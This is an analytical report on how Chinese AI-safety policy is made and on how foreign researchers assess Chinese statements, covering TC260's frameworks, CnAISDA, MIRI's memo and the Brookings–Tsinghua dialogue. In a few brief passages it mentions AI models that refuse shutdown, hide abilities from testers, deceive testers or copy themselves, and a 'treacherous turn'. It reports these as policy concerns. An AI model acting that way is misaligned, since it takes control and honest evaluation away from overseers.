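Xi repeated the three measures at WAIC in July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes the passage in a collection of encouraging Chinese statements, which it presents as evidence of a desire to coordinate. MIRI is an American research institute that warns of extinction from superintelligence. By July 2026 the promise was two years old, so it is fair to ask what officials had done about it.

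They had created some institutions. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes would be an especially strong signal. CnAISDA partly fits that description, though in Chinese it is called only a research network. The cities of Shanghai and Beijing also set up AI safety bodies in 2024. Shanghai's opened a week before the plenum, so it cannot have been a response to the decision. By January 2025, Concordia AI had seen no news of the Shanghai body's activity.

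In early 2025, Concordia AI found references to AI safety in high-level government plans for public safety and emergencies, which is where one would expect them if Sheehan's interpretation is right. TC260 also listed possible standards on loss of control and on the use of AI in cyberattacks.

No binding rules on catastrophic risk followed, even when lawmakers added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC worked through TC260's voluntary framework rather than hurrying to issue more binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. There is even less evidence on budgets, and Concordia's account of the 2026 plan and work reports mentions no money for AI oversight.

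### A test for single lines

Readers can ask six questions about any such sentence and give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The plenum's clause scores 6 out of 12.

| Question | Answer for the plenum's clause | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Position: do the surrounding passages support the claimed meaning? | Mostly, but the clause shares a sentence with cybersecurity | 1 |
| Novelty: is it new? | New for the Central Committee; the State Council used similar words in 2017 | 1 |
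| Repetition: do senior leaders return to it? | Yes, in 2025 and twice in 2026, with more detail | 2 |
| Official commentary: do official explanations support the claimed meaning? | Only in part; the explainer left out frontier risks | 1 |
| Assigned agency: is a named body responsible? | No | 0 |
| Later action: did anyone have to do something? | New plans, standards work and a research network, but no binding rule on catastrophic risk | 1 |

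Which questions a sentence scores on matters more than its total score. Repetition and commentary are better evidence of what leaders care about than of what companies will have to do, which is easier to judge from whether an agency was assigned and whether action followed. Sheehan's main claim, that AI safety had risen on the leadership's agenda, therefore looks sound. Concordia's prediction that implementation was certain is still unproven.

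The decision's sentence on generative AI introduced nothing new, because the CAC's rules were already in force. But the CAC was clearly in charge, and developers registered 238 generative AI systems in 2024 alone. An analyst looking only for new language would have missed the sentence that mattered more to Chinese companies.

The Party gave itself until 2029 to complete the plenum's reforms, so the score for the safety clause could still rise. It would rise if the leadership named a body to run the oversight system, or if a regulator made developers test for loss of control before launching a model.

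## How Carnegie traces the making of Chinese AI rules

Agencies have to turn a clause like the plenum's into rules before it affects companies, and outsiders see little of that work. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) proposed studying it by "reverse engineering" finished regulations, breaking each one into terms, concepts and requirements and tracing each part to the people and arguments it came from. He planned three papers around this method. In February 2024 he applied it to China's first two major AI regulations, one on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in a feed, and one on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video.

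The search often starts with an unusual phrase. "Algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) is rare enough that Sheehan could trace it through state media. It appeared every couple of months in business stories between 2014 and 2016, then more often from late 2016. Many of the later articles discussed the technology's risks, and several attacked one news app. This coverage led him to the dispute that started the regulation.

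### The policy funnel

Sheehan's model of Chinese AI policymaking has four layers, which he draws as a funnel.

| Layer | What happens there | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world roots | A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem, and economic conditions limit what a remedy may cost | Companies, users, the public |
| Xi Jinping and Party ideology | Leaders' priorities determine what counts as a problem | Xi, the central leadership, Party newspapers |
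| World of ideas | People propose, attack and adapt remedies | Scholars, think tanks such as CAICT, journalists, corporate lobbyists |
| Party and state bureaucracies | Agencies write the rules and bargain over them | The CAC, several ministries, the market regulator |

In the last layer, a bureau of the CAC consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for one regulation, and may ask a few of them to write parts of it. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus and then to the ministries. The CAC publishes it for comment, revises it and shows it to the ministries again before issuing the final text, which other agencies often co-sign.

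Sheehan surprised most foreign readers by finding no sign that Xi had managed AI regulation in detail, the way he had managed the "zero COVID" lockdowns. State media did not describe Xi as directing the rules, and the rules lacked the uncompromising character of his personal interventions. He still set the direction, and others could not contradict him.

The funnel shape is a little misleading, because Sheehan says ideas "pinball" between layers and the order varies. Since the model permits any order, it is hard to refute, and it is more useful as a list of places to look than as a theory of what will happen.

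### The recommendation-algorithm rules

The news app was Toutiao, owned by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. People's Daily replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website criticized recommendation algorithms three days in a row, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan's explanation is that the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now an algorithm made that choice.

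In early 2019 the CAC asked the AI Industry Alliance to set up a technical committee led by CAICT. The committee drafted a company pledge and a set of technical requirements that became a certificate for news apps. That December the CAC issued broad content rules, in which it told platforms to use their algorithms to present "positive" information. A year later, the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a list of subjects that needed legislation, which Sheehan credits to the CAC.

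Press coverage and academic research helped bring delivery riders into the regulation. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how algorithms at the delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and some died. Its reporters drew on years of fieldwork by Sun Ping, a sociologist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and other scholars. The article caused a public outcry, and in July 2021 seven agencies issued guidance on protecting riders. Article 20 of the CAC's regulation requires companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest.

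Between the August 2021 draft and the final text in December, the market regulator became a co-signatory and the regulation gained a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan reasonably attributes the ban to that agency, but he is inconsistent about Article 20, which protects workers. In one passage he treats it as an addition to the draft, and in another he says the August draft already protected workers. The second account fits his timeline better, since the agencies had issued their guidance in July. On that account, Article 20 is not evidence that public comments changed the draft.

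The regulation also created the algorithm registry, and Sheehan's tracing is least certain here. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, an expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. But Chinese officials already kept registers of everything from books to car colours, so they had little need for New York's example. Sheehan presents China's openness to foreign ideas as a channel for American influence, but his evidence in this case is only one expert's suggestion and a resemblance between two databases.

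### The deep-synthesis rules

In February 2019 an internet user put the actress Yang Mi's face into a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip went viral, and its maker apologized and removed it within two days. By April a legislative subcommittee had proposed amending the civil code to ban such fabrications. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. In November the CAC and two other agencies required labels on fabricated audio and video.

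The technology company Tencent had film, games and social media businesses that could use AI-generated content. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in state media. The Central Committee still used "deepfakes" that December, but the CAC's January 2022 draft used Tencent's term.

Sheehan admits that how the term got into the draft "remains a mystery", but he thinks Tencent's report may have partly backfired. Tencent's researchers had described many uses besides face-swapping to advertise the technology's benefits, and the regulation covers those uses too, including text. The biggest change therefore came before the CAC published a draft. The later ones he identifies are that the industry and public security ministries signed the final text in November 2022, and that the registry gained a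 separate process for companies that provide technical support. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing, and the CAC soon started on new rules.

### What the evidence leaves out

Most of Sheehan's sources are Chinese-language documents that others can check, including drafts and final texts of the rules, newspapers, Tencent's report, and a slide deck from the Alliance's committee. He found a user manual for the registry with screenshots showing that the CAC asks for much more information than it publishes, including the datasets behind an algorithm. He also spoke to company staff and to people who had advised on the drafting.

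These sources are good evidence of when an idea entered public debate, but weaker evidence of why officials preferred it to another, because most of the drafting happened "behind closed doors". Advisers can explain some of those choices, but they gain standing by appearing influential, and some advertise their role, so their word alone is weak evidence. Those who spoke to Sheehan said that the *Renwu* article had led to the protections for riders, and the public record of the outcry and the guidance that followed supports their account.

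Tracing finished regulations back to their sources also turns up mainly the ideas that succeeded. Sheehan's cases show that a sociologist or a magazine can influence a Chinese regulation, but not how often. The proposed AI law offers a contrast. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing one, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024, but none did. Scholars wrote their own versions, one of which added protection for whistleblowers in 2025, according to Concordia AI. In October 2026 Concordia AI was still reporting on expert drafts. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues that the government has become more cautious and that academic debates now seem to have limited influence on policy. If so, the "world of ideas" had more influence in 2021 than it does today.

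### Whether the rules bind anyone

Sheehan argues that these texts are worth studying closely because their requirements change how companies build their products, and therefore what China exports and what its researchers work on. Many foreign analysts disagree because, in his summary, Xi and the Party have unchecked power to disregard their own rules, which makes the rules meaningless. He accepts that this objection has some basis in reality.

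His second paper supports that reply. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan that adjusting the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan says it now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest, though riders' conditions apparently remain grueling. Officials do depart from the written rules, but sometimes they are stricter. The regulation only asked companies to file within ten working days of starting a service. For generative AI, regulators began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. This made the registry work much like licensing, although the 2023 rules had not changed the procedure.

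The objection is much stronger where the state itself uses AI. Sheehan writes that the regulations protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state, and police were detaining leaders of riders' strikes while ministries were drafting protections for riders. This limit matters more for catastrophic risk, because a rule that binds Alibaba might not bind a military laboratory, and the leadership could waive the rule for a company whose model it considered vital.

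### How the Association came about

Carnegie has since published a similar study about catastrophic risk, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents to reconstruct the founding of CnAISDA. They attribute it to "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their reputation and contacts to promote an idea until officials adopt it. The main ones were Zeng Yi and three people who work at Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former diplomat.

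Britain and the United States announced safety institutes at the 2023 summit, providing a model for a Chinese one. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a UN audience a slide that named a national network. The network launched in Paris in February 2025.

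The founders avoided a contest by combining existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The most surprising member is an industrial research centre under the industry ministry that has little background in AI. It may be there to represent the interests of development. The Association's address and phone number are at Tsinghua, and it had no apparent staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, had £50 million a year and more than 100 employees.

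Singer and colleagues said they could not establish the Association's exact relationship with the government, and thought Beijing backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They proposed the July 2025 WAIC as an early "litmus test" of the Association's influence at home, based on whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

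The commitments have been weak, since China still has no binding rule on catastrophic risk. But its leaders are paying more attention. Xi opened the next WAIC himself, and in September 2026 he pressed for AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). However, TC260 had written about loss of control five months before the Association existed, so Xi's officials had other sources for the idea. Singer and colleagues expected the Association to have influence mainly through its members, who were already well connected. That is plausible, but it makes the Association's own contribution almost impossible to measure.

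### TC260's three frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a better test, because the committee revises it every September and readers can compare the versions.

| Version | Main additions | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Risks inherent in AI and risks from its use | A future possibility: AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans |
| 2.0 (2025) | Jobs, open-source models, knowledge of weapons, a system for grading risks | A governing principle, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
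| 3.0 (2026) | AI agents, robots, automated cyberattacks | Reports of models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities from testers |

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (October 2025), Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework was meant mainly for Chinese officials and companies rather than foreigners. It came with an official English translation, and TC260 linked the project to the Global AI Governance Initiative. But the committee released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, instead of at the UN meetings a week later. It had also taken only four months to turn version 1.0 into a draft list of technical standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded that more standards, and possibly regulations, would follow. They did not claim to know how the Party ranked the framework's nearly thirty risks, but they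 expected political content to remain the top priority.

Their view of the audience has held up. TC260 launched version 3.0 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi went to the White House. But the event takes place every September, so the timing is poor evidence of a message to Washington. The announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which Xinhua's website took from the CAC, names two bodies that helped with the drafting, both part of the CAC, and does not mention the Association.

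The forecast about standards is only partly right so far. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard on grading risks, and it later published its long report on agents. But a standard on emergency response mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, an official at a CAC technical centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. If regulators still lack routine tests for these familiar problems, they are unlikely to have good tests for a model that deceives its testers.

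TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about self-accelerating AI and adds that people should watch whether it will outrun human prediction and control. It also proposes research into shared norms for catastrophic risks, but calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Legal scholar Wen Yuheng told China Daily, in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark even though it is voluntary.

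The new version's principle on loss of control repeats phrases from Xi's WAIC speech two months earlier, including one about always keeping AI under human control. Xi's words now shape AI policy texts more directly than Sheehan found in 2023. But TC260 had adopted the principle of preventing loss of control ten months before the speech, so Xi probably endorsed an idea that was already circulating in the bureaucracy.

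### Applying the model to loss of control

The dates in Sheehan's history allow a rough comparison. The starting points are debatable, especially for loss of control, where the table starts from TC260's first framework.

| Issue | Early alarm | First binding rules | Dedicated regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | September 2017 | After 27 months | After 51 months |
| Deepfakes | February 2019 | After 9 months | After 45 months |
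| Chatbots | November 2022 | After 8 months | After 8 months |
| Loss of control | September 2024 | None after 27 months | None after 27 months |

If a dedicated rule on loss of control took as long as the two older regulations, it would arrive between June and December 2028, so its absence now means little. The wait for a stopgap rule, however, is already as long as the longest earlier one. Regulators moved fastest when the public could see the problem, as with Zao and ChatGPT. Loss of control has not yet caused a comparable scandal in China. If a Chinese model did visible damage, regulators might issue a rule within months.

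Some of the earlier regulatory system is clearly still in use. The CAC again leads, working through committees, pledges and voluntary standards, and it could add new tests to the registry. It has guided all three frameworks, although Sheehan thought in 2023 that its lead might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content.

The motive for regulating applies less well to loss of control. Toutiao directly threatened the Party's control of the news, and an official can tell whether a chatbot's answer breaks a content rule. No one has an equally simple test for whether a model would resist being shut down, and a strict rule could slow an industry that the leadership wants to grow. Companies would also have more reason to lobby than Tencent did in 2020, because they would have more to lose. Sheehan's model is therefore a good guide to who would write a rule on loss of control and what tools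 they would use, but a poor guide to whether they will write one.

Carnegie's approach would be least useful if Xi took personal charge of AI rulemaking. According to Sheehan, Xi's interventions tend to be hard-line and leave little room for trade-offs, so a rule made that way could appear without the years of workshops and drafts that let outsiders anticipate earlier rules.

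## How Oxford researchers and others compare documents and collect quotations

Sheehan traces one Chinese regulation at a time back to its origins, while other researchers work with many texts at once. Some compare Chinese and American documents to find subjects on which the two countries might agree. Others collect statements in which Chinese leaders and scientists express worry about AI. The results can look alike because both consist largely of short extracts. But researchers who compare documents also have to report disagreement, which those who collect quotations can leave out.

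### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones. Only one of its eight authors, Lujain Ibrahim, gave Oxford as an affiliation. Another author, Jeffrey Ding, had in 2018 disputed the story of a Chinese AI race.

They gathered the documents in April 2024. They took government texts from a policy database and Concordia AI's October 2023 report, and added white papers and technical reports from companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. That was a good choice, since a text written for an international audience may not commit anyone to much.

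Researchers fluent in both languages then read each document line by line, picked out 430 passages and labelled them using categories adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policy. Two authors separately graded how far the countries agreed on each of eight risks and 13 ways of governing AI.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting stakeholders |
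| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

A "strong" grade meant that most passages showed the same understanding. A "moderate" grade required only some common ground alongside key differences, which would describe almost any two governments that had written at length about AI. The four strong grades are therefore the most informative. None is about catastrophic risk, and agreement that products should be reliable is unsurprising because it is hard to imagine a government objecting to that.

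The American and Chinese passages also come from different kinds of author. Executive agencies wrote 85% of the American passages, many of them in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On the Chinese side, companies wrote 48% and Party and state bodies only 34%. On robustness, for example, Siddiqui and colleagues compare an American standards agency with Alibaba and an industry white paper. Agreement between these sources does not show that the two governments agree. By the time the paper came out, many of the American passages no longer described American policy, because Trump had rescinded Biden's order five months earlier, in January 2025.

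### Whether similar words had similar meanings

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for differences in meaning as they read, but they had no formal test for them. For example, CAICT's safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, while Biden's order concerned how much AI would help someone develop a weapon, compared with what was already on the internet. A model that refuses to print a recipe might pass a content test and still help a chemist who asks a series of harmless-looking questions. Siddiqui and colleagues explained this difference, yet called the overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "quite strong".

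Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar gap in evaluations. Both governments wanted developers to test models before release, but Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content. Colville, writing for the China Media Project, noticed the same gap when he compared the companies' safety pledge with the content standard. It made him doubt that the two sides had much in common, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues saw it as a subject for official talks. Both conclusions are reasonable, because governments that already ran the same tests would have less to discuss.

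The evidence for some grades is thin. On the Chinese side, the strong grade for consulting stakeholders relies partly on the variety of people listed as authors of technical standards and on scholars' draft laws that no legislature has adopted. The paper also gives no figure for how often the two graders agreed before they discussed their differences, so readers can't tell whether another pair would have produced the same table.

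Siddiqui and colleagues discussed only the strong and moderate categories in detail because they wanted topics for dialogue. They warned that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Their paper is useful for finding topics diplomats could discuss, but much less useful for judging whether the two governments fear the same things.

### The thirteen entries in MIRI's memo

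MIRI published its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* in April 2026 and updated it in July and October. The October version has 13 entries, which MIRI offers as evidence that the Chinese government and prominent figures want to coordinate on AI. The entries are sorted below by speaker and audience.

| Speaker | Occasion | Date | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, UN ambassador | UN Security Council | July 2023 | Foreign |
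| Foreign ministry | Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Foreign |
| China and other governments | Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Foreign |
| Xi Jinping | Meeting with Biden | November 2024 | Foreign |
| Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | World Economic Forum, Davos | January 2025 | Foreign |
| Li Qiang, premier | WAIC | July 2025 | Foreign and Chinese |
| Xi Jinping | WAIC | July 2026 | Foreign and Chinese |
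| TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Chinese |
| Zeng Yi, scientist | UN Security Council | July 2023 | Foreign |
| Zeng Yi | Open letters and an interview | 2023–2024 | Foreign for the letters; unclear for the interview |
| CnAISDA and its leaders | Website; a warning by Andrew Yao | 2025 | Mainly foreign |
| Xiao Qian, policy scholar | Article in China-US Focus | April 2025 | Foreign |
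| Zeng Yi and Xue Lan | Panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders | April 2026 | Foreign |

Eight entries come from officials or state bodies and five from experts. Four of the five expert entries feature scientists, and Zeng Yi appears in all four. Only TC260's framework is clearly aimed at a domestic audience, though Yao's warning and Zeng's interview may have reached Chinese audiences first. MIRI writes that China has "consistently" signalled its willingness since at least 2017, but its only evidence from before 2023 is a footnote citing DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan.

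The officials and the experts also talk about different things. All five expert entries mention extreme dangers such as extinction. Only three of the eight official entries quote anything about AI escaping human control: Zhang's speech, Xi's WAIC speech and TC260's framework. The other five are about cooperation, competition, general principles or nuclear weapons. A reader who skims the list may attribute Zeng's fears to the foreign ministry, whose quoted text contains no such fears.

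MIRI has made the memo more accurate over time. In April it quoted The Economist's account of the Third Plenum, in which the reference to endangering humans came from the magazine, not the Party. MIRI had removed the quotation by July. In the July version it introduced Xi's speech by saying that he "warned that AI could escape human control", and in October it kept only his own words. Both earlier versions dated the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025, four months too late. Singer and colleagues published the Carnegie paper that MIRI cites in the same entry that June, so MIRI may have mistaken the paper's publication date for the founding date.

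MIRI still leaves out a more important caveat when it calls the Association "China's own AI safety institute". Singer and colleagues found that the Association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models independently.

### What a list of quotations can prove

A list like MIRI's disproves the claim that nobody important in China talks about losing control of AI, because one genuine quotation from Xi is enough. But it can't show how common the concern is. Suppose China has 10,000 AI experts. If 1% of them fear extinction, a researcher who needs only a few quotations has 100 people to choose from. If 90% fear it, the list could be identical. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to survey a random sample of experts, or choose a group in advance and record everything its members said on the subject, including dismissals.

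Whether an opinion is typical matters less for top leaders, and hardly at all for Xi, whose opinion counts for more than that of most experts combined. The difficulty with Xi is knowing what he meant and what he will do.

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐), and looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They said their search was not systematic and that they had not tried to describe the debate over whether the risks were real. People who think the risks are imaginary seldom write about alignment, so the search terms alone would have missed many of them.

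Their list is more balanced than MIRI's in one respect, because it lets readers see that one document, TC260's requirements for generative AI, covers both kinds of *anquan*. Wasil and Durgin quoted its advice to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, as well as its rules against content that violates "core Socialist values" and its instruction to suspend users who repeatedly enter "illegal" material.

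The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to audiences in China, so the scientists were probably not tailoring their remarks to foreigners. But the essay covers three men who had been among the most vocal on safety, so it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree with them.

The essay also shows what short quotations leave out. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was describing how hard it is to control neural networks, and the dangers he had stressed were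 biased algorithms and deepfakes, but in a list of quotations his remark would look like a warning about rogue AI.

### Shared authors and shared sources

Several reports that agree are stronger evidence than one only if their authors reached their conclusions separately. Statisticians count *n* estimates as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones if their errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another. If ρ were 0.5, for example, four reports would count as 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among reports on Chinese AI safety, but the links between their authors suggest that it is well above zero.

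| Work | People in common | Material in common |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Ding is an author; Carnegie's Singer, Oxford's Kayla Blomquist and Concordia's Jason Zhou commented on drafts | Concordia's 2023 report; Ding's translations |
| Singer and colleagues | Singer also belongs to two Oxford groups | Sheehan's 2024 article; Ding's newsletter |
| MIRI | None named | One footnote each to DigiChina, Carnegie and Concordia |

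Of MIRI's 19 footnotes, 16 lead to speeches, official texts, news reports or other sources outside this circle. The research groups are more closely connected. Singer and colleagues write that Yao "has been described as a 'giant'" of computer science, and their footnote leads to Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie. Yao's Turing Award supports the description, but a reader would expect a source outside Carnegie.

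Researchers from Oxford, Carnegie and Concordia have also written together. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) has 16 authors, including Sheehan and Singer from Carnegie, Tse and Ng from Concordia, and several people from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which the Oxford initiative published, has 29 authors, including Tse and Oxford's Robert Trager.

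A public good, such as a stable climate, is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies and countries will spend too little on AI safety because they bear the costs while others share the benefits. But safety research may also make models more capable, which gives rivals a reason to keep it secret.

The claim that the idea has "gained significant traction" internationally needs more independent evidence. The paper cites four statements, all from July to September 2024. Only two, a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety and a Chinese report that Shanghai AI Lab released at WAIC, call AI safety itself a global public good. The other two use the term for AI or for pooled scientific knowledge. The Chinese report's author list includes a K. Jia and a J. Zhao, apparently the Kai Jia and Jing Zhao who are among the paper's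 16 authors. If so, two of the paper's authors helped write a report that it cites as evidence that the idea has caught on. A footnote in the appendix gives these names, but a table there describes the report's authors only as "government and academic institutions".

Few people know this subject, and a Carnegie paper written with Concordia's help probably contains fewer mistakes about China than one written without it. Co-authorship is therefore not a sign of bad faith. Blomquist and colleagues also state that they do not necessarily agree with every point. But the descriptions of Chinese interest in the idea by Carnegie, Concordia and Oxford are not three separate confirmations.

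### One warning in three reports

A paper from 2021 is easier to miss, because the people who cite it describe it differently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* for a Chinese engineering journal. They warned that if AI set off an intelligence explosion, in which it rapidly improved itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The last two of the seven authors were Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen.

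Sheehan quotes these words as an early sign of concern among influential scientists, and stresses Gao's access to the Politburo. Wasil and Durgin quote the same sentence and attribute it to scientists in Peking University's computer science department. The essay on Chinese scientists discusses the paper as part of Huang's thinking. Someone who reads all three could easily mistake one paper for three separate sources: a politically connected scientist, a leading university department and the head of a state-backed laboratory.

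The paper took the idea of a "treacherous turn", when an AI that has seemed obedient stops obeying, from Western writing on superintelligence, so its warning was not independent of Western research. It also said that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the security of artificial general intelligence. That remark is evidence against the view that its authors' concern was widespread, and it is less likely than the warning to appear in a collection of warnings. The essay's author, who takes the scientists seriously, found the paper "rather meandering" and often unclear. Sheehan himself reports that in July 2024 Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility.

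Numbers can spread in the same way. A September column in the online magazine Jewish World Review repeated Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of safety papers had risen by about 60%. The columnist then wrote that the challenge "isn't convincing China to take the risks seriously". The count alone can't support that claim, because it doesn't show whether safety's share of Chinese research has grown.

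Chinese media also report on foreign coverage of China. The International AI Safety Report 2026, whose writers include Concordia's Ng and Carnegie's Singer, covered TC260's framework and the pledge by 17 Chinese companies. China Daily then wrote that the report had "highlighted" the framework. A later analyst might cite that article as evidence of foreign recognition of Chinese policy, although the framework's contents come from TC260 alone.

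## What the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has published

Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents to find subjects that American and Chinese officials could usefully discuss. By then, participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been discussing some of those subjects for more than five years. The dialogue began in October 2019, with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) organizing the Chinese side, and has mostly covered weapons, military decisions and the danger of unintended war. The participants' essays, glossaries and proposals are useful evidence on military AI, but much less useful on loss of control over frontier models.

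### Who takes part

In Brookings' 2025 webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that the idea for the dialogue came up at a conference in Beijing in July 2019. After a session on AI, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said people in both capitals were speaking of an AI arms race while the two countries hardly communicated about it. He hoped rules agreed between two powers would spread to others, as he thought norms against nuclear proliferation had.

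Fu helped lead the first rounds with John Allen, then the president of Brookings and a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. Colin Kahl, who ran defence policy at the Pentagon under Biden, later took over the American delegation. The Chinese group that wrote the first glossary had 14 members, including two professors at the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

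The teams first met in Beijing, then in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. They have since met in Bali and Dubai and several more times in Munich, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

### The first two publications

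The teams kept the dialogue confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) each wrote an essay about the first three rounds for *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Allen listed three points that both teams had affirmed: AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and to keep civilian harm in proportion; the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control; and the talks should continue. He added that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

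Fu's essay is harder to use as a record. She wrote that both sides agreed on the need for military restraint, and in the next sentence that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". A reader could easily think both sides agreed on the prohibition too, but Allen doesn't mention it. He also leaves out a Chinese proposal to grade weapons on five levels of autonomy. Part of Fu's essay is diplomacy, since she closed with a list of Beijing's recent initiatives and an assurance that China was ready to work with the United States.

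In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* added a point of agreement, that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed this principle that November. The statement describes positions the two teams share, but Americans evidently wrote it, since it says that the United States has "a notable lead over China" and should win allies' support for "its vision". For the official talks due to start within weeks, it suggested discussing accidental escalation, AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes, but it did not propose loss of control as a topic.

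### Why there are two glossaries

On 30 August 2024 the teams published their definitions of military AI terms, the Americans in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and the Chinese in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The teams chose not to write shared definitions. According to Brookings, they preferred to compare the definitions each government's own agencies had published rather than settle for the "lowest common denominator". Definitions vague enough for both governments to accept would have hidden the disagreements the experts were trying to find.

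Dong Ting of CISS, who worked on the Chinese glossary, valued the exercise because it made the teams ask why they defined terms differently. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), she also argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit their interests. If she is right, drafting a single text would have become a negotiation, and the experts had no authority to negotiate.

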